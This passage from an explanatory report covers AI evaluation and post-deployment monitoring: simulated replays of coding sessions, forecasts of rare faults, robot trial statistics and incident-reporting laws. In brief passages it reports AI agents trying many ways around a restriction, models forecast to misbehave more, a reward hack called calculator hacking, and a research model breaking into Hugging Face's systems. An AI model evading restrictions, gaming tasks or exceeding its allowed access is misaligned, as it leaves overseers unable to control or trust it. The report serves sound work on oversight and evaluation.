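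- The original session, so that it can return the same result if the agent issues the same command, including any temporary failure.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it can run some commands for real.
- A database of commands and results from other sessions.
- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look things up without changing anything.

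They tested this on roughly 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI staff used GPT-5.4. A judging model compared the real and simulated versions of the last part of a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds of help, which is about what guessing would produce.

A simulation can be convincing but inaccurate, because a made-up error message can look normal. Replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 gave better evidence of accuracy, since the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. The same method forecast that the next model, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more often in most categories.

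The original session is less useful when the new agent takes a different path. This is a serious limitation when testing persistent models like the one OpenAI withdrew from its staff in 2026. If an old model stopped at a restriction and the new one tries 200 ways around it, the simulator has to invent the results of most of those attempts because the records don't contain them. OpenAI still found the method useful enough to keep, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from simulated internal coding work.

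### A public version for outsiders

Outside researchers cannot repeat these forecasts exactly because they do not have developers' production traffic. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish the anonymised transcripts.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to detect a large difference between models, but it would be unreliable for a small one.

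Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Auditors could therefore use public conversations to compare models from several companies, which they could not do with one developer's traffic. The WildChat conversations all came from users of OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how accurate the results would be for other companies' models. The study also has not shown that old chat transcripts help predict how agents behave.

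### Forecasting what the sample does not contain

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a fault that occurs once in ten million. At a billion messages a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

Developers could find rarer faults by replaying more of the conversations in which they expect trouble, then correcting for the unequal sample. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million conversations, and 90% of cases arise in the 1% of conversations that are about medicines. The rate in that group is about one in 11,000, so replaying 100,000 of those conversations would produce about nine cases, compared with 0.1 from 100,000 chosen at random. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It works only when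 the developer has some idea where the fault will appear.

Jones and colleagues' 2025 method, which extrapolates from the riskiest test queries, can go further beyond the sample. Write the chance of a bad output from the riskiest query as 1 in 10ᵏ. On the scale they use, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same fraction. For example:

| Number of queries | k | Chance of a bad output from the riskiest query |
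|---|---|---|
| 100, measured | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000, measured | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000, forecast | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000, forecast | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Testers who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see nothing wrong. They could still learn from the forecast that one of 100,000 users may send a query with a fairly high chance of getting a harmful answer.

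Deployment simulation estimates how often a fault will occur in ordinary use, while the method of Jones and colleagues can estimate how bad the worst query will be. Their forecasts have a much wider margin of error than the simulation's, but can cover faults the simulation would never encounter. The method also requires knowing which bad output to look for, so it would not have discovered calculator hacking. Both methods assume that future queries will resemble those already collected, and a new ability or a new kind of attack could make that assumption false.

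### Field tests with ordinary users

A replayed conversation contains what a user typed to an old model, so it cannot show how people would respond to the new one. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024, instead has ordinary people use the application in a field test, which it combines with model testing and red teaming.

The pilot's scenarios included an assistant that should discuss television series without spoiling the plot and another that should plan meals around a person's dietary needs. Replaying a meal-planning conversation could show whether a new model puts nuts in a recipe after a user has mentioned an allergy. A field test can also show whether people think to mention the allergy and whether they notice the nuts. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots found its largest losses in exchanges of this kind.

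People can also describe their experience in a questionnaire, which may reveal things a transcript doesn't show. For example, a user might politely thank the assistant for a meal plan and then throw it away.

Field tests are slow and small by comparison. OpenAI can replay hundreds of thousands of conversations before a release, whereas if 300 people each held one conversation without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The volunteers are also acting out a scenario, like the people in the Oxford trial. A developer could sensibly use simulation to find faults in a model's replies and keep field tests for products whose results depend heavily on what people do next, such as a tutor or a medical assistant.

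## Robots in factories and homes, 2025 to 2026

Testing a robot with ordinary users is even slower than testing a chatbot, because somebody has to put the objects back after every attempt. Most factory robots repeat motions that an engineer has programmed, so testers can establish what they will do with a few checks. Newer robots run a learned policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" into movements. A policy may fold one towel and drop the next, so testers have to repeat each task many times.

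### Why twenty trials settle little

A thorough comparison of one policy, OpenVLA, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human work, according to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025). Small changes in lighting, camera angle or object position can alter the result, and so can wear in the robot. If testers run one policy in the morning and another in the afternoon, the difference in results may partly reflect the change in sunlight.

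Because trials are expensive, researchers run few of them. Suppose a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, a share p of 70%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, with n trials and z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The robot's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A rival that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials has an interval of 30% to 70%, which overlaps considerably with the first. Even two identical robots with a true success rate of 60% would finish at least four successes apart about a quarter of the time over 20 trials each.

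To reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers need

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353

trials of each policy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives 356 using a slightly more exact formula. At five minutes a trial, including the reset, the comparison would take about 60 hours. Measuring one policy's success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials, according to another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

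Published tests are usually much smaller. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 recent papers and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none gave confidence intervals. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company that promotes its own benchmark, but other researchers describe the same practice. *HABIT* (2026) used 20 trials per condition, which it calls standard, and says that more would be impractical. Its testers chose starting positions systematically to cover the main variations, which makes the trials more representative but does not remove the effect of chance.

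### Toyota's blind comparison

To find out how much a more careful test could establish, researchers at the Toyota Research Institute (TRI) compared two ways of training a policy (TRI LBM Team, 2025, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*). One policy learned a single task from scratch. The other first learned from about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then was trained further on that single task.

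The team ran 1,800 real trials, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. The tasks ranged from turning a mug the right way up to coring and slicing an apple. The procedure had four steps:

1. Show the evaluator a picture of the starting arrangement laid over the live camera view, so that they can move the objects until the two match.
2. Run each policy once from that arrangement, in random order, without telling the evaluator which policy is running.
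3. Restore the arrangement between runs, and choose a new one only after every policy has had its turn.
4. Have the evaluator record success and answer yes-or-no questions about progress, such as whether the robot grasped the apple.

Changes in light during the day affect all the policies about equally. Blinding also prevents evaluators from being more generous to the policy they expect to win. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the trials and disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.3% of them.

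Across all the tasks, the broadly trained policies did better, but the difference was less clear on individual tasks. On five difficult new tasks, success rates differed clearly on only two, and progress scores on four. The team concluded that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

The test still had limitations. After the trials, the team discovered an error in how it had prepared the training data, but repeating the real trials was too expensive. The team also tested only one trained copy of each policy, so it could not measure how much the results depended on the random seed. It made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see. The results are therefore good evidence about which training method works better, but not about how reliable either policy would be in a kitchen.

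Sequential tests can save some of this effort. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare two versions of a towel-folding policy. One version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the other in 92%, and about 20 trials of each would have been enough to tell which was better. But 100 trials of each were not enough for two policies that succeeded 68% and 76% of the time at putting a carrot on a plate.

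Scoring partial progress can reduce the number of trials further. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that they needed up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size. Partial scores help engineers choose between two designs, but a customer cares more about finished tasks, since a robot that carries a glass most of the way and then drops it may be worse than one that never picks it up.

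### Trials in many laboratories

TRI kept conditions as constant as it could, but a home or factory will not match the laboratory. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks and surroundings. A central server assigned each evaluator two unnamed policies to run one after the other on the same task. Conditions had to match within each pair of runs but could differ between pairs. The evaluator scored each policy's progress, chose the better one and explained why.

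The researchers combined 612 such comparisons of seven policies into a ranking. To check it, they also ran the other five policies on every task, 4,284 trials in all, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the pairs was closer to this fuller ranking than the one from a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks. The comparison favoured RoboArena somewhat, because the fuller ranking used the same tasks and places as the pairs. It is still good evidence that testing on a few fixed tasks can misrepresent how well a policy meant for many tasks performs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* criticises the study for publishing no confidence intervals.

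RoboArena used one type of robot arm. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several robots and to homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories, with full-time operators hired to run the tests. The study collected 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The comparisons covered five robot policies and three general-purpose language models that controlled the robots through a software interface.

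Two of the language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, made more progress on the tasks, on average, than the specialised policies they were compared with. None of the eight systems did well by a customer's standards. The researchers sorted the tasks into six kinds, such as stacking or opening and closing, and no system completed more than 13% of any kind. The success rate fell from 30.7% on the tasks that people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

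The specialised policies did much better after training on 100 demonstrations of each task. Nguyen and colleagues then tested them on five tasks per robot, with 25 trials of each task:

| Robot | Best policy's average success | Worst policy's average success |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 82.4% | 36.8% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| Bimanual-YAM, a pair of arms | 93.6% | 20.0% |
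| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | 0% | 0% |

The researchers recorded the demonstrations at the test site with the same robot, so these figures describe a robot trained for its workplace and are a poor guide to how one would perform in a new workplace. The extra training also changed the ranking of the policies. On the Franka arm, a policy called π0.5 came last of the five without it and first with it. A buyer therefore needs a trial with the intended robot, task and amount of training, because a general ranking may point to the wrong product.

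The humanoid's 0% success rates are also uncertain, because a policy that fails all 25 trials of a task could still have a true success rate as high as 11%. But all five policies failed every trial of all five tasks, from carrying a box to hanging up keys, and completed on average only 13% to 23% of the steps, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

### Robots that test themselves

Researchers can also run more trials if a person doesn't have to score and reset each one. In AutoEval, one model judges from a camera image whether the robot succeeded, and a separate policy puts the objects back. The system alerts a person if an object falls out of reach or the motors won't restart. Zhou and colleagues trained the first model on about 1,000 images and the resetting policy on about 100 demonstrations, which took a few hours for each new scene.

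One station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Across five tasks, its scores correlated at 0.94 with those from human-run trials. In a series of 450 trials of one policy, the scores began to fall after about eight hours, apparently because the cheap arm's motors had overheated. A short test would miss this decline. The researchers now pause the tests for 20 minutes every six hours, which makes policies easier to compare, but a factory operator who runs the same arm all day would want to know about the decline.

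AutoEval also discards and reruns trials in which a motor fails, often because the arm has hit something hard. A policy that regularly crashes the arm could therefore get a good score, even though an employer would probably consider those collisions the most important failures.

### Checking simulations against real trials

Simulated trials are cheaper still. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real test scenes, and reported that policies' simulated results closely tracked their real ones. Zhou and colleagues later found SIMPLER less dependable. It worked well for opening a drawer, but one policy that was good at putting a toy aubergine in a sink did very badly in simulation. SIMPLER also could not simulate cloth at the time. Zhou and colleagues were promoting an alternative, but they checked both methods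 against real trials, and one large mismatch is enough to show that simulated scores can be misleading.

A high correlation can hide such errors. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and does not directly measure whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. It recommends also using a measure that penalises ranking mistakes by the difference in the policies' real performance. For each policy, the tester finds the largest such difference between it and any policy the simulator wrongly ranked above or below it, then averages these differences across all policies.

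Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time in the real world. If one simulator swaps the first two in its ranking, the differences for the three policies are 5, 5 and 0 points, and the average is 3.3. If another swaps the last two, the differences are 0, 35 and 35, and the average is 23.3. Each simulator swaps only one pair, but a company that relied on the second might choose a far worse policy.

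### Robots at work

About five million robots work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Humanoids are a tiny part of that total. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most are still in laboratories and showrooms.

The companies that make the robots publish most of the figures on their work. These are some of the more specific ones:

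| Robot and place | Who published the figures | What they reported | What a buyer would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at a BMW car plant in South Carolina | Figure, November 2025 | More than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts loaded | Stoppages, misplaced parts and human interventions |
| Digit at a GXO warehouse in Georgia | Agility Robotics, November 2025 | More than 100,000 containers moved | Hours run, dropped containers and human interventions |
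| Figure's humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes | Figure, September 2026 | 56% of household-task trials completed | Number of trials, damage and time taken |

Totals like the first two show that a robot can do a real job for months, which a laboratory test cannot show, but they do not give a failure rate. Figure's target at BMW was to place more than 99% of parts correctly in each shift. At exactly 99%, 900 of 90,000 parts would be misplaced, and someone would have to find and move them.

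*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in home trials, and that Figure counted a trial as successful only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. For a claim about unfamiliar homes, the number of homes matters more than the number of trials, because ten attempts in one living room are weak evidence of how the robot will do in another. If each home counted as a single trial, the 95% interval for the 56% would run from about 39% to 72%, which is still clearly above 9%. At a 56% success rate, somebody would need to be nearby to finish the tasks the robot doesn't complete.

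Arkhangelskiy timed four policies moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and compared them with people operating the same arm by remote control. The best policy took about seven times as long per item as the people did, counting each unrecoverable failure as four minutes. People were also still faster than humanoids in car factories in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

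Injury rates are the hardest to establish. If nobody had been hurt during Figure's 1,250 hours at BMW, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one injury every 417 hours, or almost five in a 2,000-hour working year. No factory would accept that rate, so 1,250 hours without an injury would be very weak evidence of safety. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed the employee for poor performance. The dispute would be easier to judge if robot makers published records of damage and near misses along with the hours run.

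### How remote help hides failures

Remote operators can take over many of these robots when they get stuck. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered to have an operator guide the robot through chores it could not yet do. In a *Wall Street Journal* reporter's test that month, an operator controlled the robot throughout its chores.

Remote help from an operator is a sensible way to make an imperfect robot useful, and each intervention can provide a demonstration for later training. But it also makes the robot's own ability hard to measure. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks, finishes 850 alone and another 140 after an operator steps in, and fails at 10. The customer sees a 99% success rate, although the robot finished only 85% of the tasks alone.

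The robot's success rate without help could be anywhere from 85%, if every rescued task would otherwise have failed, to 99%, if the operators were only being cautious. California's disengagement reports for driverless cars had the same ambiguity. A company can narrow the range by letting the robot continue in a random sample of the cases where an operator wants to step in, provided that doing so could not hurt anyone or break anything valuable.

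The success rate that customers see may also stay the same while the software gets worse. If an update doubled the rescued tasks from 140 to 280 and the operators kept up, customers would still see 99%, but the company would need more operators. At three minutes a rescue, the time spent on rescues would rise from seven hours to 14. If the robots spend five minutes on each task, 1,000 tasks take 83 hours, so one operator could look after about 12 robots before the update but only six after it.

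These averages assume that the robots ask for help at different times. A new kind of packaging could confuse all of them at once, and a network failure could cut off every operator. A useful deployment record would therefore include the tasks finished without help, the number of interventions, the operators' time per robot-hour and the longest wait for assistance. For robots in homes, it should also show when operators could see through the cameras, since customers who accept a robot in the bedroom may not accept a stranger watching through it.

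### What safety standards test

Companies that build and install industrial robots usually follow ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other covers the finished installation, including its tools, fences and sensors. Engineers measure how long the robot takes to stop and how far it moves before stopping. They check its limits on speed and position, and confirm that a single fault will not disable an important safety function. Where people work within reach of a moving robot, engineers also measure the force and pressure of a collision and compare them with limits for different parts of the body.

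Much of this works for learned policies too. A separate safety controller can enforce a speed limit whatever movement the policy commands, so nobody has to predict everything the policy might do. If the policy sends the arm to the wrong part, the arm will still move slowly and stop when a person comes too close.

A walking robot can still be dangerous after it stops, contrary to one of the main assumptions of robot safety. Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot takes half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensors must detect them at least that far away, plus an allowance for the robot's own movement and for sensor errors. But a humanoid that loses power may fall over, and one that is 1.7 metres tall could land on somebody standing well over 0.8 metres away. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting a separate standard,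 ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless trucks in warehouses and includes tests of whether the trucks detect people in their path. ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots, but its 2014 edition came out years before companies offered humanoids with learned policies for general housework.

None of these standards sets a minimum success rate for a learned policy with unfamiliar objects. Limiting force doesn't prevent every accident, because a slow, gentle arm can still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove or leave a knife within a child's reach. Retraining the policy leaves the motors, brakes and safety controller unchanged, so the old stopping tests remain valid, but it may change how the robot handles the bowl or the knife. A factory can limit the danger by fencing off the robot and giving it only a few known parts, whereas a household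 robot has to work among children, pets and objects left on the floor.

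## Laws on monitoring and incident reports

Companies can follow technical standards when they test an AI system before selling it, but the law determines whether they must keep monitoring it afterwards and tell a regulator when it hurts somebody. By December 2026, the United States had required crash reports for automated cars for five years. Most of the rules for other AI systems were new or had not yet taken effect.

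### Crash reports for automated cars

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order applies to self-driving cars, including prototypes with a safety driver, and to cars with driver assistance that can steer, brake and accelerate while the driver keeps watch.

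The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless cars, the company must also report a crash within five days if any vehicle needs a tow. It must report less serious driverless crashes that damage property by the 15th of the following month.

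These rules cover any crash in which the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company must still report a crash if its software handed control to the driver just beforehand. The five days begin when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from an unverified news story or customer complaint. Late or incomplete reports can bring penalties of $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

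NHTSA publishes most of each report, but a company may ask it to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Outsiders need these details to work out why a car crashed and whether an update fixed the fault.

Companies originally had one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) says companies complained about keeping staff on call at weekends and about errors in rushed reports. The agency often did not follow up for several days, and most companies contacted it directly about the most notable crashes. Extending the deadline therefore probably did little to hinder investigators.

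### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, education or policing. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to cars and aircraft, which have their own product laws.

**Testing in real conditions.** Article 60 lets developers test a high-risk system on real people before selling it. The developer must send a test plan to a national authority and wait for approval. Where national law allows, the developer may also start if the authority has not answered within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended by six more. Participants must normally give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

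In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which widened Article 60 to include regulated products. A new Article 60a lets each country allow similar tests of cars, aircraft and factory machinery, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Article 60a leaves out the condition about reversing decisions, presumably because a collision can't be reversed. The consent rule also protects only people who take part in the test, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car, as Elaine Herzberg did in Tempe.

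**Monitoring after sale.** Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as people use it. Much of the data comes from customers, and the Act also requires them to monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

The European Commission was going to require a standard template for these plans. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Without a required template, a company can fit the plan to its product, but weak plans will be harder to spot by comparison.

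**Serious incidents.** Article 73 covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious damage to property or the environment. The provider must normally tell the national authority within 15 days, but within 10 days after a death and 2 days after a disruption of critical infrastructure. It must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

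The Commission's draft guidance would give customers 24 hours to inform the provider of an incident, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Companies in industries with equivalent reporting rules would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. For example, the maker of a medical AI system that contributed to a death would report it under the medical-device rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission also wants companies to keep records continuously, because evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident.

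### When the European duties begin

The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

Articles 60, 72 and 73 are outside the postponed part of the Act, so sources disagree about when they apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists monitoring and incident reporting as applicable to makers of regulated products since August 2026. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports.

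In slides included in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the Commission said that duties outside the postponed part of the Act may formally apply, but that the postponed part contains the article defining a high-risk system. Until that article applies, no system counts as high-risk, so the duties bind nobody. The slides describe the proposal, but the final law postpones the same part of the Act, so this reading is the more convincing one.

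Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a company puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Until then, it may keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

This exemption makes more sense for lifts than for machine-learning models. A hiring model sold in 2027 and never updated could become less accurate as jobs and applicants change, but Article 72 would not require the company that sold it to check.

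The Omnibus moved machinery, such as factory robots, out of the main high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including monitoring and incident reports, to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

### General-purpose models in Europe

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this duty a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Reports go to the Commission's AI Office.

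Companies can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice or show in another way that they comply. The code gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days. It has to describe the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. Companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and public databases. Without this duty, a company that monitored less would have less to report. Companies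 that sign must also give users and other businesses a way to report incidents to them.

### American rules for the most capable models

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

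The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Deception by a model can count without an injury, but only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

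OpenAI's research model injured nobody when it broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so whether California's law required a report probably depended on whether the model deceived OpenAI and how much danger the deception revealed.

The developer is the first to judge whether the law requires an incident to be reported. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company looks for incidents through automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators and the press, then investigates them and decides whether it must report them. If it wrongly decides against reporting an incident, the state may never learn of it, although California protects employees who report serious dangers.

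New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The main federal change in 2026 concerned access to models before release. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice. *The Information* reported in November that the administration was refusing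 to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what the government tests or what would make it object.

These are the main reporting duties as they stood in December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | Makers of automated and driver-assistance systems, and operators of driverless cars | A serious crash | 5 days | NHTSA | In force |
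| US crash order | Makers and operators of driverless cars | A lesser crash with property damage | 15th of the next month | NHTSA | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | A serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Voluntary code; the underlying legal duty is in force |
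| California | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for urgent cases | In force |
| New York | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

### What incident counts measure

Several voluntary databases also collect reports of AI failures. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, whose editors group news stories about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. The European Commission (2025) says that reporting under the AI Act should match the OECD's framework where possible.

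These collections are useful for learning how systems fail and for designing new tests. They are much less useful for measuring how often systems fail, because

number of reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

If the number of people a chatbot harms falls from 1,000 to 800 in a year, while publicity raises the share of cases reported from 2% to 5%, an incident database would show an increase from 20 cases to 40. News coverage also favours unusual events. A chatbot that insults a celebrity may produce dozens of articles, while a lender's model that wrongly refuses 5,000 applicants may produce none.

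Compulsory reports reduce this problem but don't remove it. When NHTSA narrowed its order in 2025, companies no longer had to report some minor crashes, and two companies no longer had to report the same crash. The number of reports could therefore have fallen even if the number of crashes had not. NHTSA also found that companies had labelled some driver-assistance systems as driverless and some driverless systems as driver assistance. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will also learn of crashes that a rival without such data never hears about.

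### How aviation and medicine use reports

In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates the probable cause and recommends changes. The board cannot fine anyone, and courts cannot use its reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so investigators can concentrate on preventing the next accident.

Pilots and air-traffic controllers can also report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and NASA removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, which gives people a reason to disclose mistakes that nobody else noticed. The Commission's assurance that an AI incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing is a much weaker incentive.

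Drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, while American doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Analysts then look for a side effect that appears unusually often among one drug's reports:

ratio = share of this drug's reports with the side effect / share of other drugs' reports with it

If 5% of reports about a drug mention liver damage (40 of 800), compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. Publicity can also raise the ratio, so a high ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof that the drug is responsible. Regulators could calculate the same ratio for chatbots without knowing how many people use each one.

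To estimate a drug's risk, the FDA needs to know how many people took it. The FDA uses its Sentinel system to send a question to health insurers and other organisations, which run it on their own records and return totals. The FDA can then estimate the risk without collecting everyone's medical records.

### Whether reports have led to fixes

NHTSA calls its crash reports a primary source of information about possible defects, and individual cases support this. In May 2024 it began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of collisions, including some with gates and chains, and other unexpected behaviour. Companies had filed some of these reports under the order. Waymo updated its software later that year and formally recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after finding four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which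 killed a pedestrian.

These cases show that investigators use the reports, but not how many of the fixes companies would have made anyway. Waymo, for example, has its own reasons to stop its cars hitting gates. Late or incomplete reports weaken the system. Cruise paid a penalty for leaving out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in August 2025 NHTSA began examining why some of Tesla's reports had arrived months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

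The order also does not cover dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. The school-bus violations and closed-lane incidents in Waymo's recall filings did not trigger crash reports, so NHTSA learned of the bus violations partly from news stories and a school district. A rule that covered such incidents would have given regulators earlier and more complete data.

It is too early to tell whether compulsory incident reports for the most capable AI models lead to fixes. California's emergency office is due to publish its first annual summary in 2027, and the law requires it to combine and anonymize the reports. The summary may show how many incidents companies report, but probably not whether a particular company fixed the cause of an incident.

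### Linking incidents to use

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should connect information about how businesses build models into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

Usage data can change which AI system a regulator should investigate first. Suppose a regulator receives 60 reports of dangerous medical advice from one chatbot and 20 from another. If the first handled 30 million medical conversations and the second 2 million, their rates are 2 and 10 reports per million conversations. The regulator should probably investigate the second chatbot first, even though it has fewer reports.

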